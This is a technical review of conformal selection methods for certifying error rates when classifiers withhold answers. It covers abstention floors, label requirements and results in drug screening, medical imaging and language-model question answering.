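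A milder problem arises when chemists discard records of inactive compounds as uninteresting, which leaves too few inactive compounds in the calibration set. Calibrating only on the remaining inactive compounds is still valid if the choice of which records to discard did not depend on the compounds' features.

### Checks and repairs

Deliberate tampering is a separate danger. In a card-fraud test with a 10% target, Chen, Szechtman and Seri raised the average share of false discoveries from 9% to 31% by altering 20 of 1,000 cases (*On the Adversarial Robustness of Benjamini Hochberg*, 2025).

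| Assumption | Symptom of failure | Check | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad cases are no more common than before | More selections fail, and fewer new cases score highly | Label a random sample of new cases | Calibrate on bad cases only, or on the sample |
| The mix of inputs is the same | Some kinds of input become more common | Train a model to tell old inputs from new | Weighted conformalized selection |
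| The same input has the same chance of each label | Errors rise among similar inputs | Compare old and new labels for similar inputs | Recalibrate on new labels |
| Nobody tuned the score on the calibration set | Fresh cases have more errors than the estimate | Test on untouched labelled cases | Separate tuning data, or optimized conformal selection |
| Nobody screened the new cases first | Bad cases that pass the screen score unusually high | Compare bad calibration cases that pass and fail the screen | Apply the same screen to the calibration set |
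| Each batch has its own calibration set | The error rate stays above target in batch after batch | Track errors across batches | Certified threshold, or a larger or new calibration set |
| Calibration labels are right | Experts disagree about the same case | Label some cases twice | Correct the labels, or weight for known error rates |
| Each case is from a different patient | Errors occur in clusters | Count cases per patient | Keep one random case per patient |
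| Every kind of case can get a label | Some kinds have few labels or none | Compare labelled cases with all past cases | Weight by past acceptance, or label at random |
| Nobody has altered the inputs | A few scores change without explanation | Compare inputs with the original records | Secure the inputs and restore altered ones |

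## How much must be withheld and how many labels are needed

A valid guarantee can still be useless, because a classifier can meet any error target by withholding every answer. The share of cases it can answer depends on its underlying error rate, the quality of its score, and how many labelled cases are available.

### The least a classifier must withhold

Suppose a classifier would get 200 of 1,000 cases wrong if it answered them all, and the target is an error rate of at most 5% among the answers it gives. Withholding 150 of the wrong answers leaves 50 mistakes, which is 5% of the original cases but 5.9% of the 850 answers given. The classifier has to withhold at least 158 cases, which leaves 42 mistakes among 842 answers if all the withheld answers are wrong.

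Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the general formula. Let μ be the error rate on all cases, α the target and a the acceptance rate. If the selective error is at most α, the cases that are accepted and wrong make up at most αa of the total. The cases that are withheld and wrong make up at most 1 − a. Therefore

$$\mu\le \alpha a+(1-a)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad 1-a\ge\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

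For μ = 20% and α = 5%, this floor is 15.8%. It applies to every method and any number of labels, because the argument relies only on the target. Only μ is unknown, so a user can estimate the floor before calibrating. With 1,000 labelled cases and a 10% target, a cautious user would subtract 4.3 percentage points from the estimated floor to allow for sampling error.

Only a more accurate classifier lowers the floor. Kotte tested Qwen2.5 language models, released in 2024, on questions from TriviaQA. With a 10% target, the floor was 50% for the smallest model and 19% for the largest.

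### Why real classifiers withhold more

The floor assumes that every withheld answer is wrong. In the example, the 158 cases with the lowest scores would all have to be mistakes. If a share w of the withheld answers is wrong instead, the same calculation gives

$$1-a=\frac{\mu-\alpha}{w-\alpha}$$

If all the withheld answers are wrong, the classifier must withhold 15.8% of cases. This rises to 33% if half of them are wrong and 75% if a quarter are. If the score is unrelated to correctness, the error rate among withheld answers (w) equals the overall error rate (μ) at every threshold, and the classifier can't answer at all.

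Ranking every correct prediction above every wrong one is rarely possible, even with the true probabilities. If 70% of patients with identical scans are sick, withholding the prediction "sick" for those scans discards mostly right answers. Most scores also rank inputs less well than the true probabilities would. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) measures this ranking error as the share of inputs that would have to move between the accepted and withheld groups to match the ideal order.

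The table compares the floor with the share of cases that Kotte's calibrated models withheld, using the best score for each dataset and a 20% target. In CoNLL, the model picks out names in news text. MMLU-Humanities is a set of multiple-choice exam questions.

| Dataset | Qwen2.5 model | Error if it answers everything | Floor | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 3B | 55% | 43.8% | 64% |
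| TriviaQA | 7B | 45% | 31.3% | 49% |
| TriviaQA | 14B | 34% | 17.5% | 27% |
| MMLU-Humanities | 7B | 29% | 11.3% | 90% |
| CoNLL | 3B | 42% | 27.5% | 92% |
| CoNLL | 14B | 26% | 7.5% | 97% |

(The withheld shares come from Kotte's original run, which seems to predate a correction to the threshold search, so they show the rough size of the gap.)

The 14B model came within ten percentage points of the floor on TriviaQA. Part of that gap comes from a cautious threshold. Only 16% of the model's accepted answers were wrong, and the floor for a 16% target would have been about 21%. The rest comes from imperfect ranking. On CoNLL, the same model needed to lower its error only from 26% to 20%, but withheld nearly everything. Averaged over models, the best score ranked a correct output above an incorrect one about 82% of the time on TriviaQA and 71% of the time on CoNLL.

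CoNLL also has graded losses, because a model can find some of the names in a sentence and miss others. With graded losses, even a perfect ranking can require withholding more than the floor. Suppose losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that their average is 0.5, and the target is 0.25. The floor is one third, but withholding the worst third leaves an average loss of 0.33. To meet the target, the model has to withhold half of the cases. Kotte calls this part of the gap "dispersion", and no improvement in the score can remove it.

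### Labels for a certified threshold

With the exact binomial bound, the number of accepted cases needed to certify a fixed threshold, if none of them is wrong, is roughly ln(1/δ)/α:

| Target α | Accepted cases needed at δ = 0.05 | Accepted cases needed at δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 135 |
| 1% | 299 | 688 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 6,905 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 69,075 |

The number of cases needed depends much more on the target error rate than on the allowed failure probability. Making the target ten times as strict takes ten times as many cases, while reducing the failure probability by a factor of 50 takes 2.3 times as many.

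These are minimum numbers, and a good classifier will often fail the test with so few cases. With a 1% target and δ = 0.001, a classifier whose selective error is 0.5% has only a 3% chance of getting all 688 cases right. One with a selective error of 0.1% passes about half the time. To give the 0.5% classifier an even chance of passing, the user needs about 3,400 accepted cases, and the test then allows up to 17 mistakes.

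If the threshold is fixed, the user can save labels by running the classifier first and labelling only the cases it accepts. A classifier that accepts a tenth of its inputs needs 6,880 inputs to produce 688 accepted cases, but experts have to label only those 688. Searching for a threshold usually takes more labels, because the user has to know how the classifier performs at several thresholds.

More labels can't make up for a weak classifier. Kotte tried to certify 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, with targets from 5% to 20%. Using the most successful of three bounds, Kotte certified 4.2% of them when a tenth of each dataset was available for calibration, and 11.9% when 70% was. In the main run, 72 of the 80 certificates from that bound were for one easy task, extracting data into a fixed format, where the average error was 3%.

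### The smallest possible selection

Calibrating only on bad cases sets a minimum size for a selection, and ordinary conformal selection has one too. With n calibration cases, no p-value can be below 1/(n + 1), so BH can select k of m new cases only if

$$\frac{\alpha k}{m}\ge\frac{1}{n+1},\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad k\ge\frac{m}{\alpha(n+1)}$$

With 1,000 new cases, a 5% target and 99 calibration cases, BH selects either nothing or at least 200 cases. With 999 calibration cases, the minimum is 20. BH can select a single case only if the user has at least 19,999 calibration cases.

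If BH selects any cases, it must select at least a fixed share of the batch, which is 20% with 99 calibration cases and 2% with 999. Splitting the batch into smaller ones lowers the minimum number of cases, so with 99 calibration cases BH could select a single case from a batch of five. However, an FDR guarantee is less meaningful for small batches.

In *What Conformal Selection Can Certify in CRISPR Off-Target Design*, Malekpouri and Lotfi (2026) found that this minimum rules out a proposed use in gene editing. CRISPR editing uses a short guide molecule to direct an enzyme to its target in the genome, and a bad guide also causes cuts elsewhere. A design program can propose thousands of guides, but a widely used public dataset has laboratory results for only ten. Selecting one guide from a pool of 2,000 with a 10% error-rate target would require 19,999 tested guides.

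When Malekpouri and Lotfi split the ten guides into calibration and test sets, conformal selection accepted nothing in at least 96.7% of splits. With at most seven guides for calibration, no p-value could be below 0.125, so the method could never accept anything at a 10% target. The dataset lists the ten guides under 80 different strings, so counting strings would overestimate the evidence eightfold.

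The number of labels needed also depends on how well the predictor ranks the guides. In simulations based on the same data, conformal selection with a 10% target needed about 200 tested guides and a predictor whose correlation with the true number of unwanted cuts was 0.99 to find half of the good guides. With a correlation of 0.95, it found 21% even with 400 tested guides.

### Can another method avoid the minimum?

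One option is to randomize the p-values. If the version that calibrates only on bad cases has 99 of them, a new case that outscores them all would get a random p-value between 0 and 0.01 instead of exactly 0.01. Deng and Fu (2026) proved in *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets* that BH still controls the FDR if each case gets its own independent random number and the bad new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases.

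Randomizing the p-values removes the minimum but adds no information about the cases. One of Deng and Fu's simulations used 19 calibration cases, 1,000 new cases, and a 5% target. Ordinary BH could have selected either the entire batch or nothing. With randomized p-values, BH selected something in 31% of runs, but it averaged fewer than two selections per run, even though 500 of the new cases were good.

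Deng and Fu showed that giving the smallest random numbers to the cases with the highest scores breaks the guarantee. In the same simulation, the FDR rose from 2.5% to 31% because a few bad cases scored higher than all the good ones and received the smallest p-values.

Mary and Roquain (2021), in *Semi-supervised multiple testing*, found that BH needs about m/(αk) known bad cases to find nearly as many good cases as it would if the score distribution of bad cases were known exactly. Here m is the number of new cases, α is the target FDR, and k is the number of good cases that stand out clearly enough to detect. With 1,000 new cases and a 5% target, BH needs about 40 known bad cases if 500 good cases stand out, but 4,000 if only five do. Mary and Roquain also proved that when there are far fewer known bad cases than new cases, no procedure that controls the FDR can match that ideal for every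 distribution.

### Very rare errors

Suppose a hospital will tolerate one wrong answer in 10,000. With δ = 0.05, a certificate requires 29,956 accepted cases without a mistake. A cleverer distribution-free method can't avoid this requirement. If it always issued a certificate after 10,000 correct answers, a classifier with an error rate just above the target would pass 37% of the time (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37), when δ allows only 5%. At this scale, reviewers who wrongly marked one right answer in 1,000 as an error would make the target practically impossible to certify.

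Conformal selection needs at least 9,999 calibration cases to accept a whole batch at a target FDR of 0.01%, and at least 99,999 to accept only a tenth of it. With fewer than 9,999, it can't accept anything. The target limits the average false discovery proportion across batches. If the method accepts 1,000 answers in each batch, a single mistake makes that batch's proportion 0.1%, ten times the target, so at least nine batches in ten must have no mistakes.

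### The cost of learning when to answer

All these counts are for a classifier that already exists. In *Answer or Abstain* (November 2026), Jiang studies how many labelled examples are needed to learn a classifier and its acceptance rule together. Because the result concerns training, it does not change the number of labels needed to calibrate a given classifier.

The learner chooses from a known class of two-label classifiers, at least one of which makes no mistakes. It is scored under a scheme proposed for testing language models, which uses a confidence threshold t. A right answer earns 1 point, a withheld answer 0, and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t), so answering is worthwhile if the answer is right with probability at least t. Compared with a perfect score, a withheld answer loses 1 point and a wrong answer loses K = 1/(1 − t), so at t = 0.9 one wrong answer loses as many points as ten withheld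 answers.

Up to t = 1/2, withholding doesn't help. A learner that is completely unsure can guess at random between the two labels, which loses K/2 points on average, and this is at most 1 when K ≤ 2. Above 1/2, Jiang proved that the best possible average loss after n examples, in the worst case, is

$$\frac{\pi}{n}\quad\text{up to a constant factor.}$$

The number π depends on the class, on t and, for some classes, on n. For large n, it lies between half the class's VC dimension and its star number, which are both standard measures of complexity. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The star number is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains one classifier and, for each input, another classifier that labels only that input differently. Two classes can have the same VC dimension and star number and still need very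 different numbers of examples.

A learner that always answers has a loss of about K times the VC dimension divided by n. How much of the factor K it can save by withholding depends on what it doesn't know:

- **The unknown labels are coin flips.** Suppose the class allows every possible labelling of a list of facts. Seeing some facts then says nothing about the others. Guessing an unseen fact loses K/2 points on average and withholding loses 1, so at t = 0.9 withholding reduces the loss fivefold.
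- **The unknown labels are rare exceptions.** Suppose the answer is "no" for every input except possibly one. An unseen input is then probably a "no", and answering "no" is rarely wrong. In the worst case, the exception is just likely enough that answering loses as much as withholding, so withholding saves less than a factor of two once there are at least K − 1 possible exceptions.

Familiar classes can behave in either way. A classifier that outputs "yes" when a single number exceeds a cutoff is uncertain only between the highest "no" and the lowest "yes" among its labeled examples. It can withhold answers in that gap, and the number of examples it needs hardly depends on K. A classifier that separates two labels with a straight line in the plane is harder to learn. If the inputs lie on a circle, a line can separate any one of them from the rest, so every unseen input might be an exception.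 For large samples, withholding then saves only a constant factor, and a penalty ten times as large requires about ten times as many examples.

Jiang's upper and lower limits differ by a factor of about 43, so the result shows how the number of examples needed grows with the penalty, but not how many a particular project needs. The result also assumes that some classifier in the class is always right, whereas the calibration counts hold for any model.

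## Results in drug screening, medicine and language models

In most studies that apply these methods, researchers shuffle a dataset with known labels, calibrate on one part and count errors on another. Shuffling makes the parts exchangeable, so a valid method should meet its target on average, whatever the application. Testing on a random split can reveal errors in the proof or the code, and it shows how many cases a method accepts, but it doesn't show whether next year's patients or compounds will resemble the calibration set.

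### Compounds for the laboratory

Drug companies use models that predict a compound's activity from its structure. Chemists want compounds that act strongly on the intended target and weakly on "off-targets", where activity could cause harm. In *Conformal Selection for Efficient and Accurate Compound Screening in Drug Discovery*, Bai, Tang and colleagues (2024) say that the usual ways of turning such predictions into decisions are arbitrary. They compared conformal selection with eCounterscreen, an earlier method that estimates the size of prediction errors and searches for a suitable threshold. eCounterscreen needs a large dataset to limit false selections.

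The comparison used 15 datasets that the drug company Merck released for a 2012 prediction competition. These cover activity on targets and off-targets, and how the body absorbs and removes a drug. Because chemists disagree about the cutoff for activity, Bai and colleagues tried several, under which 8% to 60% of compounds counted as desirable. They report that conformal selection controlled the false discovery rate (FDR), found more desirable compounds than eCounterscreen, and used less computation.

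Merck had split each dataset by date, with the newer compounds in a separate test set. Bai and colleagues used only the older compounds, because they needed the true activities to count errors. The newer compounds would have been a more realistic test, because chemists normally screen compounds that are newer than the labelled ones.

A single cutoff also treats nearly identical compounds differently. Drugs that block the protein hERG can damage the heart, and chemists often consider a compound risky if it blocks hERG at concentrations below about 10 micromolar. Compounds predicted to do so at 9.9 and 10.1 micromolar would get opposite decisions, although laboratory measurements vary by more than this difference. In *Beyond Go/No-Go Decisions*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore sort compounds into "pass", "fail" and "indeterminate", and send the last group to a cheaper follow-up test.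 They report that a version based on conformal selection controlled the FDR on 15 benchmarks and was particularly stable when data were limited.

When the method selects compounds for "pass" or "fail", that FDR counts only borderline compounds that should have been "indeterminate" as false discoveries. A compound that blocks hERG strongly but gets a "pass" is not borderline, so it does not count as an error. Limiting this rate alone would therefore not protect a company from that mistake, which is the most expensive one.

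### Limiting the cost of inactive compounds

Bai and Jin tested SCoRE, their e-value method for graded losses, on four drug datasets. The loss was zero for an active compound. For an inactive one, it was the compound's estimated difficulty of synthesis, which a standard formula scores from 1 (easy) to 10 (very hard). A limit of 1 on the average loss per selected compound would allow a third of the selections to be inactive if every compound had a difficulty of 3, but only a fifth if every compound had a difficulty of 5.

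One of the datasets records how easily each of 906 compounds passes through a layer of intestinal cells, so an "inactive" compound is one the gut absorbs poorly. In each of 100 runs, Bai and Jin trained a neural network on 40% of the compounds, calibrated on 30% (about 270) and drew the new cases from the rest. The average loss stayed within its targets, both per selected compound and over the whole batch, and the method still selected a useful number of compounds.

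In this test, Bai and Jin changed the mix of inputs by making unusually light or heavy molecules more common among the new compounds, and SCoRE had to estimate the weights that correct for this. The change was mild, however. The chance of keeping a molecule in the new batch was 50% at a molecular weight of 400, 62% at 200 or 600, and 73% at 800. A new chemical series could easily differ much more from a company's old compounds.

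### Diagnoses from medical images

Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer* (2026) presents StratCP, which applies conformal selection to medical foundation models. These are large models trained on many images and usable for several diagnostic tasks. StratCP selects patients for immediate action while limiting the FDR, usually to 5%. Every other patient gets a prediction set, calibrated only on past patients whom the same rule would have deferred. An optional step uses clinical guidelines to put related diagnoses in the same set, so a doctor can plan one follow-up for all of them.

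The Harvard group compared StratCP with standard conformal prediction, which acts on a patient when the 95% prediction set contains a single label. The results differed by task:

- **Eye disease.** The model chose among 39 conditions from images of the retina. StratCP selected 119.2 patients on average with an FDR of 4.8%, and the standard method selected 97.5 with an FDR of 4.0%. Roughly 20 of the 22 extra diagnoses were therefore right.
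- **IDH mutation.** Doctors use mutations in the IDH genes to classify brain tumours. Among tumours that the model called mutated from a tissue slide, 4.6% of StratCP's calls were wrong, compared with 9.6% of the standard method's.
- **Survival.** The task was to find patients with a type of brain tumour who would live at least 18 months. StratCP selected 36.6 patients on average and was right about 95.4% of them. The standard method selected 2.1. Simply accepting the model's most likely answer was right 77.7% of the time.

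The standard method was too strict for two of the tasks and too lax for the third, because coverage does not determine the error rate among single-label sets.

*Tuberculosis Screening from Cough Audio* (2026) used a simple linear model to build 90% prediction sets from cough recordings and clinical information, and 68% of the people got a set with one label. A set with both labels always contains the correct one, so a 10% miss rate over everyone becomes 0.10/0.68, or about 15%, among people with one label. The measured error rate among them was 16%. When the model used only recordings, the error rate among people with one label was 22%.

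StratCP could also save time and money by replacing some genetic tests with a diagnosis from an ordinary stained slide. In the poster *From predictions to error-controlled decisions*, Jin, Moon and Zitnik estimate savings of 8.7 laboratory days and $1,650 for each patient with the most common form of glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer. For the United States, they project savings of 66,000 laboratory days and $12.5 million a year.

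Both national figures imply that about 7,600 patients a year would skip the genetic tests. If 5% of their diagnoses were wrong, 380 patients would be misdiagnosed, and the skipped tests might have caught many of these errors. A hospital would have to weigh the savings against the harm to these patients. The poster also describes the guarantee as "per-patient error control", but the FDR is an average over everyone selected.

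### Hospital stays and X-ray reports

Bai and Jin used SCoRE to decide which forecasts of a patient's length of stay in intensive care were close enough to the truth for a hospital to trust. They sampled 10,000 stays from MIMIC-IV, a public collection of hospital records, and trained a model on 5,000 of them to predict length of stay. They trained a second model on another 3,000 to predict the first model's errors, and used 1,000 for calibration and 1,000 for testing.

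The loss was the squared difference, in days, between the predicted and actual stay. Over 100 runs, SCoRE kept both the total loss and the average loss per accepted forecast close to their targets. In a related illustration, 50 patients a day await forecasts and the hospital limits the total squared error. Bai and Jin describe its data as semi-synthetic, meaning partly simulated.

Squared errors make strict targets hard to reach, because SCoRE has to allow for the possibility that the new forecast has the largest possible loss. Suppose that the largest possible error is 60 days, which gives a squared loss of 3,600. With 1,000 calibration patients, this allowance alone adds 3,600/1,001, or about 3.6, to the estimated average loss over all patients. With any target below 3.6, the method could not accept any forecasts, even if every calibration forecast were perfect. Using more calibration patients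 would reduce the allowance, as would capping the loss for errors above, say, ten days.

The chest X-ray task is to decide which machine-written reports a doctor should see. Bai and Jin used a model to write a report for each of 600 images from another public collection, MIMIC-CXR. They set aside 100 images for tuning and randomly split the rest into 200 for training a model of the loss, 100 for calibration and 200 for testing. The loss was a weighted count of each report's missing and false findings, judged against an expert's report.

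SCoRE met its targets here too, with only 100 calibration reports. With so few, no e-value can exceed 101, so for a batch of 200 and a target of 10% of the maximum loss, the version without randomization must accept at least 20 reports or none. The randomized versions came closer to the target and accepted slightly more valuable reports in total.

None of these three applications included a competing method. Bai and Jin compared methods in simulations with 1,000 calibration cases and batches of 100, where thresholds based on general-purpose probability bounds accepted far fewer cases than SCoRE. Those bounds are meant to give a stronger guarantee that holds for most calibration sets, which explains part of the difference.

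### Language models that answer questions

In July 2026, Dong and Shinnou tested certified thresholds on seven language models and two sets of questions. Their confidence score was based on semantic entropy. The model answers each question ten times, a program groups the answers by meaning, and the score is high when most answers fall into one group. They calibrated on half of the questions, tested on the other half, and repeated this over 100 random splits.

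The table shows results for three of the models with a 5% target and the exact binomial bound. All the figures except those in the first column are averages over the splits in which the method found a threshold. There were at least 96 such splits out of 100.

| Questions and model | Error if it answers everything | Acceptance rate | Error among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 12.5% | 39.0% | 3.7% |
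| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8% | 62.1% | 4.0% |
| TriviaQA, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 11.5% | 71.6% | 4.2% |
| CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 21.2% | 57.2% | 4.3% |
| CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-14B | 16.8% | 66.1% | 4.4% |
| CommonsenseQA, LLaMA-3.1-8B | 27.1% | 39.1% | 4.1% |

The most accurate model did not always answer the most questions. On TriviaQA, LLaMA-3.1-8B made more mistakes than Qwen2.5-14B but could answer more questions, probably because its confidence score separated right answers from wrong ones better. Qwen2.5-14B made nearly twice as many mistakes on CommonsenseQA as on TriviaQA, but still answered slightly more of the CommonsenseQA questions.

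Averaging only over the splits where a method finds a threshold can overstate the share of predictions it accepts. Dong and Shinnou report an acceptance rate of 23.8% for the smaller Qwen2.5-3B on TriviaQA, but the method found a threshold in only 66 of 100 splits. Counting the other 34 as zero lowers the rate to about 16%. With Hoeffding's inequality instead of the exact bound, the method found no threshold in any split for six of the seven models.

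All the errors in the table are below 5%, but the stated probability of failure does not apply to them because the algorithm searches over thresholds without correcting for that search.

A long answer can be partly right, so another approach is to filter its individual claims. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) describes a test of this approach on 4,805 answers to medical questions, which contain 81,196 claims, or about 17 per answer. The filter keeps a claim if its score reaches a threshold. The loss for each answer is the share of kept claims that are unsupported, or zero if the filter keeps none. The test uses 1,000 random splits of the answers, each with 3,363 for calibration and 1,442 for testing.

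This loss gives every answer the same weight, however many claims remain in it. Suppose the filter keeps one wrong claim in the first answer and 19 correct claims in the second. The average loss is 50%, although only 5% of the kept claims are wrong. Answers with no claims left lower the average, as empty batches lower the FDR.

Some questions also occur more than once in the medical data, and the splits keep the repeats, so the same question can be in both the calibration set and the test set. Random splitting keeps the answers exchangeable, but the result applies to a service that often receives questions it has received before.

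### Who decides that an answer is right

A guarantee on wrong answers uses whatever definition of "wrong" produced the calibration labels. For TriviaQA, where models answer in their own words, Dong and Shinnou counted an answer as right if its similarity to the reference answer, as computed by a program, was at least 0.6. Kotte required an exact match. Three of the models are the same in both studies:

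| Model | Wrong by exact match | Wrong by similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 55% | 16.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 34% | 8.8% |

The definition of a right answer probably explains most of the gap, though different prompts and samples of questions may explain some of it. Exact matching rejects right answers that are worded unexpectedly, while a similarity rule may accept wrong answers that resemble the truth, such as a neighbouring year or another member of the same family.

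How much a model may answer depends heavily on the choice between the similarity rule and exact matching. With a 10% error target, Qwen2.5-14B could answer practically every question under the similarity rule, but under exact matching it would have to withhold at least 27% of its answers, even with a perfect confidence score.

A user can measure part of this problem by checking a sample of accepted answers. The true error rate among accepted answers is at most the share that the similarity rule marks wrong plus the share that it wrongly marks right. Suppose the method certifies an error rate of at most 5% under this rule, and people find no mistakes in 300 randomly chosen accepted answers that the rule marked right. The exact binomial bound then limits the second share to 1%, so the true error rate is at most 6%. If each bound has a 5% chance of failing, both hold with probability at least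 90%.

For X-ray reports, the labels come from CheXbert, a program that marks each of 14 findings in a report as present, absent, uncertain or unmentioned. In Conformal Alignment, the 2024 method of Gui, Jin and Ren, a machine-written report counts as an error if its CheXbert labels differ too much from those of the expert's report. SCoRE's graded loss uses the same labels. The labels do not record where a finding is, so a report that puts a growth in the wrong lung can count as correct. CheXbert can also misread either report, and the expert may have missed something. The guarantee therefore covers agreement between the CheXbert labels of the two reports.

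The medical claims have a similar limitation, since their labels record whether a reference answer supports each claim. A true claim counts as an error if the reference leaves it out, and a false claim counts as correct if the reference repeats it.

Drug researchers sometimes use computed labels because a laboratory could never test the whole library. A docking program estimates how well a molecule fits into a protein, but running it on billions of molecules takes a lot of computation. In *Rapid traversal of vast chemical space using machine learning-guided docking screens* (2025), researchers trained classifiers on a million docked molecules to predict which others would get good docking scores, and used conformal prediction to control the error rate. Molecules that would score well are called "virtual actives", but many of them may not bind to the real protein.

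Laboratory experiments then showed that one selected compound bound to both receptors the researchers had targeted, the A2A adenosine receptor and the D2 dopamine receptor. The conformal guarantee only made the list of candidates a reliable substitute for docking every molecule, and played no part in these experiments.

Human judgments are a more direct standard when the task is to judge text. In *Trust or Escalate* (2024), Jung, Brahman and Choi use language models to compare answers, and they bound how often the accepted verdicts disagree with people's. Uncertain comparisons go to a stronger model. A model that makes the same mistakes as its human annotators would still meet the target disagreement rate.

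### Moving to other cameras, slides and datasets

Tests on data from a different source are rarer, and their results are worse. *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* (2026) set the rules for accepting a diagnosis on one collection of skin images, then applied them to photographs taken with smartphones:

| | Original source | Smartphone photographs |
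|---|---|---|
| Coverage of 90% prediction sets | 90.4% | 84.2% |
| Cases accepted | 32.4% | 11.5% |
| Error among accepted cases | 2.1% | 7.0% |

The classifier was less confident on the unfamiliar photographs and withheld predictions on far more of them, which must have prevented many mistakes, but the error rate among the accepted cases still more than tripled. Monitoring the acceptance rate would have revealed that something had changed, but measuring the increase in errors would have required labels.

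Kotte found the same weakness in language models. When a threshold calibrated on one dataset was applied to another on which the model's error rate was above the target, the error rate among accepted answers exceeded the target in 14 of 16 cases. Adjusting the threshold after each answer did no better at any of seven step sizes, although it worked well when the data changed gradually. A monitor given the true result for every question, including the withheld ones, correctly certified none of the 16 cases, but few users could label that much data.

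Even a random split of a single dataset can mislead if it separates related cases, such as cells on the same microscope slide. *PathoSafe* (2026), a study of pathogen detection, calibrated a certificate by treating each cell as independent. When the researchers split the data again and kept related images together, the certificate held in only 20% of the splits. Calibrating by slide avoids this error but loosened the bound by 0.266 with the number of slides available in the public data.

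All the medical and language-model results above come from existing datasets. No doctor acted on StratCP's selections in these tests, and Jin and colleagues list prospective trials, which would follow new patients, as future work. Such a trial would have to give the confirmatory test to at least a random sample of the selected patients to find out which diagnoses were wrong.

The number of patients needed depends on what the trial is meant to prove. If the true error rate is 4.6%, as measured for the IDH calls, the trial would need about 8,000 selected patients to have an even chance of showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%. To show that it is below 10%, 89 selected patients would be enough if at most four were misdiagnosed, which would happen about 60% of the time.
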